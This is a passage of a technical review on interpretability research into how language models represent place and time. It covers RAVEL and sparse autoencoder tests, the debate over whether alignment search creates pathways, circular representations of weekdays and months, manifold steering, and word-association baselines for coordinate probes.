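Much of the later work with RAVEL concerns sparse autoencoders. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether four of them separate a city's country from its continent. GPT-2 small is a weak model, and the test used only the 40 cities with single-token names for which it gave both the country and the continent correctly. At layer 1, swapping individual entries of the activation scored about 70%, and alignment search about 95%. The best autoencoder scored 73%, and the other three scored between 43% and 59%.

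Part of the problem arose before any swap, because replacing the activation with its reconstruction from one of the autoencoders reduced the model's accuracy on questions about these cities to 1% or less. The 95% for alignment search also needs some caution, because the test swaps used the same 40 cities as the training swaps.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including a version of RAVEL that keeps only country, continent and language for cities. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, had the best RAVEL scores. A supervised search, included as an upper reference, scored 0.87.

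Karvonen and colleagues also used trained masks to pick the features to swap, whereas Huang and colleagues used a classifier. The low cause scores for coordinates in the 2024 test, 17.4 and 21.2, may therefore be due more to a poor choice of features than to a lack of suitable ones. Running the newer procedure on latitude and longitude would test this.

Other studies have narrowed the task in the same way. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, found that country, continent and language can generally be separated, though results were weaker for Llama-3. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the same three attributes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) includes latitude and longitude only among the attributes that swapping language should leave unchanged. The 2024 scores for Llama-2-7B appear to be the only detailed published figures for swapping coordinates.

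### Can the search create the pathway that it finds?

Alignment search adjusts thousands of numbers until the model gives the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can succeed by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Three internal units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit equals x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. The third alone passes x to the output.

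Now we run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The formula above changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5, but the third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds 1. The difference between the two runs came from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and the swap used it to change the second unit, which is normally 0.

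Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The task was to finish sentences that first name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John handing an object to someone, so that the right completion is "Mary". They searched for a direction among the neurons of layer 8 that would make the model prefer "John". Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name (the gap between the two logits) by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the neurons' output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the activations of all the neurons at once slightly increased the preference for the right name, so these neurons normally contribute little.

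They found the same pattern for facts about places in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A search can find a direction that makes the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared once they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model ignores.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include four of RAVEL's five authors, defend the search in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the direction in GPT-2 small changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they regard this as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that a single component that shifts half of the preference matters, because three such components together would change the answer.

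Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing on the facts about places. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably not work for any other pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Wu and colleagues' technical argument is weaker. They apply the test of Makelov and colleagues to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the input to the output. After removing the part that the output ignores, they calculate that a swap from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test would reject a sound direction. But the remaining vector has a length of about 0.45, and a swap along a direction uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the mismatch worse, but it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also passes the corrected test,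 because this network has only one output, so the toy example cannot show whether the test works.

RAVEL avoids the worst of these problems. Its searches train on many cities, and one of its two tests uses cities left out of training. It also edits the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. Every update at a token position goes into that stream, and in GPT-2 small they found no direction in it after layer 8 that leaves all later components unaffected. Swapping activations along a direction found there changed the predicted name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for swapping the whole stream.

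This protection is weaker for cities. The GPT-2 task edited the final token, where the model makes its prediction. RAVEL edits the city's name, and later tokens may have taken information from that name in earlier layers, so the edited activation is not the only possible route to the answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about their own method, *HyperDAS*, which trains a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each swap. It achieved the best RAVEL scores at the time on Llama3-8B, but they caution that a method this powerful might add information to the model instead of finding what is already there.

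One check would be to swap the whole activation at the city's name and see how often the latitude changes. If that almost never worked while the subspace swap worked 48% of the time, the subspace swap would probably be activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Huang and colleagues give only an overall score for the whole swap, 40.5 averaged across all five types of name in RAVEL.

### One map or several separate facts

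Suppose that Llama-2 has a single internal map and its later layers compute a city's country from its position. Giving Paris the latitude of Tokyo would move it to 35.7° N, 2.4° E, which is in Algeria. The model should then place Paris in Algeria and Africa. RAVEL would count both answers as failures of isolation, because the country and continent are supposed to remain France and Europe.

On this view, the high isolation scores for latitude are evidence against a single map, at least at layer 16, where a swap can change the stated latitude and mostly leave the country unchanged. But the multi-task search was trained to avoid affecting the country, so if one subspace feeds both answers and another feeds only the latitude, the search will find the second. The model might also have worked out the country from its map before layer 16, in which case changing the map there would not change the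 country.

The difficulty of separating latitude from longitude is also surprising for a map with a north–south and an east–west axis. The two coordinates vary fairly independently across cities, more so than country and language, so a search should be able to change one without the other. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model may store the coordinates of a city as one item, since texts usually give them together.
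- It may represent position along other lines, such as closeness to well-known places. A swap would then move both coordinates at once.
- Both numbers may lie in a part of the activation that serves numerical answers in general, as the spillover in Heinzerling and Inui's experiments would suggest.

Only the second of these involves anything like a map. The third would be easy to test with a city's population, but RAVEL doesn't include that attribute.

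A mixed position would give the clearest evidence. If a search trained only on latitude gave Paris the latitude of Tokyo, and the model then answered "Algeria" when asked for Paris's country, it would have to be combining Tokyo's latitude with Paris's longitude, since neither city's stored country is Algeria. RAVEL's scores would miss this, because they only measure whether the model answers "France" or "Japan".

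## Steering dates and longitudes along a curve instead of a straight line

Most of the edits described so far treat a coordinate as a straight axis, so adding more of a direction should move a city further along it. Longitude is different because it wraps around at 180°, which Chen and colleagues accounted for by using great-circle distance. Months also repeat. If a model represents such a property as a circle, a straight edit between two points on it passes through the inside of the circle, where the model never produces activations.

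A linear probe can score well on a circle and still be a bad guide for steering. Suppose a model stores a longitude ψ only as the point (cos ψ, sin ψ). For places spread evenly around the globe, the linear readout with the smallest squared error is

ψ̂ = 114.6° · sin ψ

and its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61. If the places were spread evenly between 90° W and 90° E instead, the best readout of the same circle would reach 0.99, so a high score can't tell a circle from a line.

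Suppose we edit Tokyo's representation, at 139.7° E, along the direction of the formula above until the reading rises by 57 degrees. The cosine stays at −0.76 and the sine rises from 0.65 to 1.15. The new point lies outside the circle at the angle for 124° E, so an edit meant to move Tokyo east has moved it 16 degrees west.

### Circles of weekdays, months and years

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which also appear in the RAVEL tests. An autoencoder needs many dictionary features to represent a circle, and those features point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

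In GPT-2 small, three groups showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 GPT-2 groups on whether their two main coordinates could be split into independent features. A circle can't be split this way, because fixing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. They had already picked out the three circles by eye, and these ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

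These are representations of calendar words, such as "Monday", "April" or a year written in the text. Representations of recalled facts, such as the year that a model associates with Karl Popper or a song, may have a different shape.

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday and month circles by intervening on them, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Of 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. Engels and colleagues did not test the year circle, which they had found only in GPT-2.

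For the edit, they trained a probe to map the activation at the starting day to a point on a circle:

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α numbers the days (for months, 12 replaces 7). They then put in the point for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, which removed any other copy of the day at that token.

In the early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the logit of the new answer was on average 2.58 above that of the original one, or odds of about 13 to 1. Using the plane that the autoencoder had found worked nearly as well, with a gap of 2.01. Moving the point to other angles and distances from the centre changed Mistral's answer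 to follow the angle.

The rest of the activation held only an average, so the position on the circle must have been enough to set the starting day. The experiment had no random-plane control, but as with Modell's years, that matters less when an edit has to produce one particular answer.

### Llama adds the numbers and converts the result

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning August half-way round the circle of months.

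They found the month circle at the month's own token, as Engels and colleagues had. But the model combines the two inputs at the last token of the question, in layer 18, and a probe could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues then used alignment search to find the part of the activation that holds the result, and copied it between prompts:

- **From sums to calendar questions:** copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should give February. For weekdays, months and hours, the model gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it did about as well as without an edit.
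- **From calendar questions to sums:** copying from "six months after August" into a sum should give 14. The expected number came out in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. No edit produced the name of a month.

Two questions whose answer is March, with sums of 3 and 15, led to different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the 12-month year at that point. Engels and colleagues' result still holds in a narrower form. Changing the circle at the month's token changes which month the model starts from, but the model (at least this version of Llama) doesn't count by moving around the circle.

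Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the sum from layer 18 as a position on its own set of circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 sits at 4. The probes were trained only on addition, but when the researchers used them to set a new sum in the calendar questions, the answers changed to match.

In an independent replication, *Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), such edits produced the intended weekday in 55% of cases, against 14% by chance, and the intended month in 65%. In another run, editing one layer produced the intended weekday in 44% of cases, but applying the same edit at five layers produced it in only 6%, probably because the combined edit was far too large.

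Yudin also removed the twelve probe directions from layer 18, which only lowered accuracy on weekdays from 69% to 67%. But when he trained new probes at each layer, removing the directions they found at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone cut accuracy to about 25%. Questions about capital cities were unaffected. The two results for layer 18 are hard to reconcile unless the new probes found directions that the earlier ones had missed.

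### From Monday to Friday by two routes

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) directly compared straight and curved edits in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. This work, also from Goodfire, used Llama 3.1 8B and questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface in activation space.

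They averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between two answers, either along the curve or along the straight line. Both routes start and end at the same activations and differ only in between.

Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, while steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows this between Monday and Friday.

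Yudin repeated the Monday-to-Friday walk at layer 18. Steering along the curve produced the five days in order, while the midpoint of the straight line produced Sunday. This is almost exactly what we would expect if the days were evenly spaced on a circle. Neighbouring days would be 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0° and Friday at 205.7°, so the shorter way between them would run through the weekend. The midpoint of the straight line would lie halfway between the angles for Saturday and Sunday, at 22% of the circle's radius from the centre.

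To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, to the model's unedited output probabilities. For each point on a route, they measured how far the edited probabilities p lay from the nearest point q on that curve,

d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when the two match, and added this up along the route. The table also gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

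| Task | Departure, straight | Departure, curved | Distance correlation, straight | Distance correlation, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Steering along a straight line produced outputs 2.6 to 3 times as far from normal as steering along the curve did. Part of the curve's advantage comes from how it is constructed. It runs through averages of real activations that already produce the answers in question, and Yudin calls each step "essentially a dictation".

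Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a test in the opposite direction, which gives stronger evidence for the curve. They chose outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² values were 0.47 and 0.24.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

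A smooth curve through the seven weekday averages also includes points between the days. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these points are meaningful, since adding "very late" before "on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL in *Spokes, not a Ring*, and concluded that weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

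When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, like a staircase. It changed smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had. Few layers remain after layer 28 to process the edit.

Time of day caused real but small shifts, at most 6.3° when neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues also moved the weekday's representation halfway to that of the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas edits of the same length along a direction outside the circle that separates "late" from "early" changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other.

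So a curved edit may be smooth without passing through anything the model represents. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be unusually prone to this because there are only seven of them. By contrast, there are towns at most longitudes and songs from every year, so the model is more likely to use the space between two values.

### Curves that do not close

Ages and letters don't repeat, and in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments they lie on open curves. Steering along a straight line worked poorly for them too. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem when steering the mean of a bell-shaped distribution of numbers from 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight line made the distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while following the curve kept its shape.

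Curvature matters for years and latitude, which have two ends. Suppose release years from 1950 to 2020 lie on a semicircle, with 1950 at (−1, 0), 1985 at (0, 1) and 2020 at (1, 0). A probe along the horizontal axis puts them in the right order. Adding 1 along that axis to the activation of a 1950 song moves it to (0, 0), where the probe predicts 1985. But this point is as far from a real 1985 song's activation as from a 1950 song's.

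Modell's probe for Llama-2-7B allows for such bends. An ordinary probe reads one quantity, the year z. Modell's method learns several functions of the year, f₁(z), f₂(z) and so on, that a linear readout can predict well, and then finds the direction u that carries each one:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Steering towards 1987 means adding a multiple of φ(1987). Llama represents some functions of the year more precisely than the year itself. Five of these functions together separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, which one straight direction can't do. Steering to a later decade then means switching one signal off and another on, as well as moving further along an axis.

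These edits often produced a year close to the chosen one, which is the best evidence that a curved representation of recalled years affects answers. Showing that the curve itself matters would also require straight edits of the same length to fail on the same songs, films and books.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) come closest to an ablation in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. One of their tasks gives each of three people a birthday such as "the day Pius X became Pope" and asks who is oldest, so the model has to recall the years. They fitted lines, circles, semicircles and clusters to the activations from this and other questions about time. Adding noise to the fitted subspaces consistently harmed the models' reasoning, while equal noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. This suggests that the models use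 the information in the fitted subspaces, but the test can't distinguish a curve from a straight line, because noise would do the same damage to either. The scores for how well each shape fit were also often close.

### A globe that nobody has turned

The natural curved shape for places is a sphere. In October 2024, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict a landmark's position in three dimensions instead of its latitude φ and longitude ψ:

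(x, y, z) = (cos φ cos ψ, cos φ sin ψ, sin φ)

He used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, leaving out about 7,000 of the 40,000 because the model could not name their country. On held-out places, the average straight-line distance between the predicted and true positions was 535 miles.

The post doesn't test any edits to the model, so it shows only that a globe can be decoded from the activations. It also reproduces the flat atlas from the same model. Regressions can fit both shapes to the same activations, so a good fit to one doesn't settle which shape, if either, the model uses.

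Two papers from 2026 also report only decoding results. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* found a correlation of 0.931 with longitude after changing where it cuts the loop open, and suggests that the model may represent longitude as circular. *Sky sphere representation in language models* found a sphere of positions in the night sky. But the models' knowledge of celestial coordinates is much more accurate than this sphere would allow, and the paper leaves open what the sphere is for.

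No published study appears to have edited globe coordinates and measured the answers. Modell's curved surface for places in the United States has functions that pick out many individual states, but he did not steer along it. A good test case for the globe would be Suva, the capital of Fiji, at 178.4° E. Moving it 10 degrees east takes it across the 180° line to 171.6° W, about 200 km from the island of Niue. An edit that rotates longitude around the globe should make the model more likely to name Niue or Tonga as the nearest neighbour. A straight-line edit would instead push the longitude toward 188.4° E, a value that no place in the training data has.

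### How much of the weak steering the curve can explain

The wrap-around at 180° can explain only a small part of why steering worked less well for longitude than for birth years. In Heinzerling and Inui's tests on Llama 2, the rank correlation between edit strength and answer was lower for longitude than for latitude, by 0.14 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger one. The wrap-around could explain at most this gap, because latitude, which doesn't wrap around, also did worse than birth years.

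It also does not explain the results in GPT-Neo, where edits based on great-circle distance already accounted for the shape of the globe but did about as well as edits based on squared error in the country-classifier test.

A curve that bends without repeating is a better candidate for latitude, but it doesn't easily explain the results of the city swaps in RAVEL. A curve changes the path between two values, which matters much less when the edit copies the value from a real city, as RAVEL does. Those swaps still failed to carry over the latitude more than half the time. The copied part might clash with the rest of the original city's activation, but that would be a problem on a straight axis too.

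The curve account works better for large edits along a learned direction, which should go wrong more often the larger they are if the account is right. The birth year the model gave for Popper fits this only loosely, because a weak backward edit along the fifth direction had almost the same effect as one ten times as strong. This pattern looks more like Gupta and colleagues' staircase than a smooth curve.

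A direct comparison for latitude would need few new methods. An experimenter could fit a curve like Modell's to the latitudes of the world's cities, then move each city to a chosen latitude along the curve and along a straight line, using edits of equal length. The shape of the representation would explain much of the earlier weakness if only the curved edits brought the stated latitude to within 2 degrees of the target, but not if both kinds of edit failed.

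## Whether the coordinates are a by-product of word associations

Straight and curved edits both assume that the model represents a position for each place. Another possibility is that it represents no positions, and the probe turns other information into degrees and years. Llama-2 learns which country, language or era goes with a name, as any system that predicts words would, and the probe could compute coordinates from these associations. Steering along the probe direction would then do little, because no later layer would use a latitude.

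### How a list of countries can pass for a map

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves with the example of a probe that adds up country features. They expect Llama-2 to have nearly perpendicular features of this kind.

A probe that recovered only the country of each place would score extremely well. *World Properties without World Models* includes a predictor that receives the true country of each place and returns the average coordinates of that country. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above the 0.911 of the best linear probe on Llama-2. For places spread over the whole world, a high R² is therefore hardly evidence that a model represents coordinates rather than just countries.

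A made-up example with three countries illustrates what this would do to steering. Suppose that a model has one feature each for Norway, Egypt and Argentina, all perpendicular and of length 1, and that the countries' latitudes are 60, 27 and −34. The probe direction is then w = (60, 27, −34), with no constant. An Egyptian city has the features (0, 1, 0), so the probe reads 27. Since |w|² = 5,485, the smallest edit that raises the reading by 35 degrees gives

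(0, 1, 0) + (35/5,485) × (60, 27, −34) ≈ (0.38, 1.17, −0.22)

The probe now reads 62, which is higher than the Norwegian value. But Egypt is still the strongest feature, and is slightly stronger than before because its latitude is positive. A later layer that names the country with the strongest feature will still output "Egypt". Norway would overtake Egypt only after an edit of about 166 degrees, which would raise the reading to 193° N, an impossible latitude because the North Pole is at 90° N.

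The edit becomes weaker as the list of countries grows. With 200 countries and a typical latitude of 28 degrees, |w|² is about 157,000, and an edit of 35 degrees raises the Norwegian feature by only 0.013. The numbers for a real model would differ, since the features of neighbouring countries probably overlap, but the general pattern matches GPT-Neo, where the edit to Tokyo shifted the scores of several countries in the expected direction but left the answer as Japan.

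Answers to questions about the latitude itself are harder to interpret. The model in the example still answers 27 if later layers look up the latitude of the strongest country, but 62 if they add the countries up as the probe does. The orderly changes in stated latitudes that Heinzerling and Inui found are therefore compatible with a model that stores only countries.

### Leaving whole countries out of the training data

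Gurnee and Tegmark tested the country account by leaving out one country at a time, training the probe on the rest, and predicting the locations of places in the omitted country. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, and blocks of time.

They scored each prediction by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted locations fall closer to the target place's true location than its own prediction does. An error of 0 means no other prediction comes closer, and random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

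| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the model had only country features, the probe could not locate places in a country left out of its training data. That country's feature would never be active in training, so the regression would give it no weight and predict the same default point for every place there. The error for world places more than doubled, but it stayed well below 0.5. Maps of the predictions showed that the probe usually put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, though not in the right place.

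Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They are cautious because the model could have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders. For example, a feature for Scandinavia would be active for Swedish, Danish and Norwegian places. The probe could learn that feature's weight from Sweden and Denmark, then place Norway roughly correctly even if the model had no map.

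The same caution applies to time. The error for historical figures barely rose when a century was left out of the probe's training data, but this is a mild test. Someone who died in 1450 is associated with many of the same words as people who died in 1390 and 1510, so a feature for the late Middle Ages would let the probe estimate dates in the missing century.

Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, and the error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. This supports their claim that the model represents cities and landmarks in the same way, but it isn't evidence against the country account, because lakes and mountains are in countries too.

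In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out one continent at a time. None of the representations he tried passed. For Llama-2-7B, the R² over all the left-out continents was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. The typical longitude error for places in the Americas was 152 degrees. This test is severe even for a model with a real map. Without the Americas, the probe has almost no training examples far west of Greenwich, so it has to extrapolate, and a linear probe of a curved map would make large errors outside the range it was fitted to.

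### What the letters of a name give away

Some information about location comes from the name itself. About a quarter of the world places originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read from the name of a state. But the model still processes "Iowa" a few tokens earlier and can carry that information forward to the last token. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* uses even more explicit strings that include the country, as in "Manhattan, United States".

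*How High Is 0.6?*, a reanalysis from October 2026, measures how much the spelling of a name gives away. It counts every run of two to four characters in each name and trains ordinary regression methods on the counts, using the same division into training and test names as the original probes. No language model is involved. The R² from spelling is the floor, and the paper calculates how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

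share = (R² of the probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For world places and the 70-billion-parameter model, this is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.77.

| Dataset | R² from spelling | Share covered, 7B | Share covered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
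| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

New York City is the clearest failure. The 70-billion-parameter model's score of 0.36 lies within the 95% confidence interval for the spelling score (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's 0.22 lies below it. Names of places in the city often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may make better use of these clues. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities, but their scores for New York do not support this, and neither does the error of 0.433 for missing boroughs, which is not far from chance.

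By contrast, spelling predicts the release dates of songs, films and books poorly, so the model has to supply most of the date information that the probe reads. One likely reason for the poor predictions is that Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the train-test split, so a regression could not learn a creator's dates from one title and apply them to another. Modell also steered these dates with some success.

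The shares are approximate. They are calculated with 1 as the best possible score, which makes them too low, but a better method of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower them further. The paper also states that its method does not test whether a model uses the information a probe reads.

### Word vectors with no model behind them

Static word embeddings are a closer stand-in for word associations than spelling is, because they are learned from the words that appear near each word. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared Word2Vec embeddings with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 by training probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities. The probes were typically wrong by 2,500 to 5,000 km, and the language models did not do much better than Word2Vec. With a nonlinear probe, the error was 67% lower than that of a control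 with shuffled coordinates for Word2Vec, and 42% lower for GPT-2. In Word2Vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for two cities in the same country and 0.24 for two cities in different countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark thought that this study had found so little geographic information because its largest model had only 345 million parameters. Llama-2's much higher scores support this explanation, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own datasets.

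Barenholtz represented the names of world places and historical figures by averaging the vectors of the words in each name, then trained the same kind of ridge regression on the same training names. Across three sets of published word vectors, R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The Llama-2-7B probes had reached 0.881 for coordinates and 0.785 for year of death.

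Word associations that predict longitude are often not geographical. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of eastern or western place names. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue. A regression can combine many weak associations like these.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two people or two towns with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it links with. These vectors are still static, but each belongs to one identified place or person. They covered 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the next table compares the methods on those names only.

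| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

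For year of death, the article vectors match Llama-2 to within the uncertainty of the comparison. For coordinates, their R² is about the same as that of Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller open model, but they do not match Llama-2. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors', and Pythia's is half. Pythia's R² is no better despite its lower median error, presumably because it places most names closer but makes a few very large mistakes, which weigh heavily in R².

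The comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the right person or place, whereas Llama-2 has to work out from the name which one is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the places in the dataset. Barenholtz offers them as proof that fixed word associations can be enough to produce most of the probe's performance, and he does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

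He also doesn't extend his claim to causal findings. A static vector isn't passed to later layers, so it can't be used for steering or ablation tests, and a good baseline score doesn't invalidate the result of a well-controlled intervention. The baseline weakens only the evidence from probe scores.

### Position inside a country

If Llama-2 represented only which country a town is in, it would give every town in Egypt the same coordinates. It must represent more than that if it orders the towns within a country from north to south.

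Barenholtz measured how well the predictions capture differences within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what was left. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Llama-2's lead is modest, and he concludes that most of its advantage comes from assigning places to the right country.

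But an ordinary probe may understate what the activations contain. Differences between countries make up about 96% of the variance in coordinates, so the regression gains little by fitting anything else. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. The R² of a new probe fell to 0.01 or less, so it could no longer place countries on the globe. Yet it ordered towns within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. For historical figures, the same procedure left a correlation of only 0.13 within centuries.

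This is good evidence that Llama-2 encodes more about a place's location than its country. This information may still be a finer set of labels, for states, provinces or regions, and some of it overlaps with the static word vectors. When Barenholtz also removed that overlap, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part left them almost unchanged.

He did not run the rest of Llama-2 on these reduced activations, so the results concern only what a probe can recover. The same reduction could be used as an ablation, and it already has a matched random control.

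The swaps in RAVEL are also evidence that Llama-2-7B stores more than each city's country. The model could state a city's latitude to within 2 degrees, and a swap could change that latitude, mostly without changing the country the model gave. If the model stored only the country, it could not give latitudes this accurate for two cities at opposite ends of a large country. But it may not use the stored latitude to answer other questions about the city.

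### A smooth coordinate from word counts

So far, "word associations" has meant something like a set of labels. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that plain word counts can also produce a smooth coordinate. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which they appear near each other. They assume that, for the names of places or times, the excess over chance depends only on the distance between the two:

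Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ · Pⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

One explanation assumes that how often two words for times appear together depends only on the time between them. For months and historical years, this fits the counts in Wikipedia well, and the excess over chance falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Embedding methods learn the main patterns of variation in these counts. Under the assumption, the patterns are waves, and the longest waves are the strongest, so each word's vector holds the sines and cosines of its position, starting with those that change most slowly.

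A linear probe can rebuild a straight coordinate by adding such waves together. For places spread evenly around a closed loop, the first n waves give

R² = (6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The probe scores 0.61 with one wave, the same as for a single circle, and 0.89 with five. It scores well even though no part of the representation is itself a latitude or longitude.

For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves that would result if associations between state names depended only on distance. These waves agreed well with word embeddings and with a language model's activations. So the model's representations of the state names vary smoothly across the map, unlike a list of separate labels.

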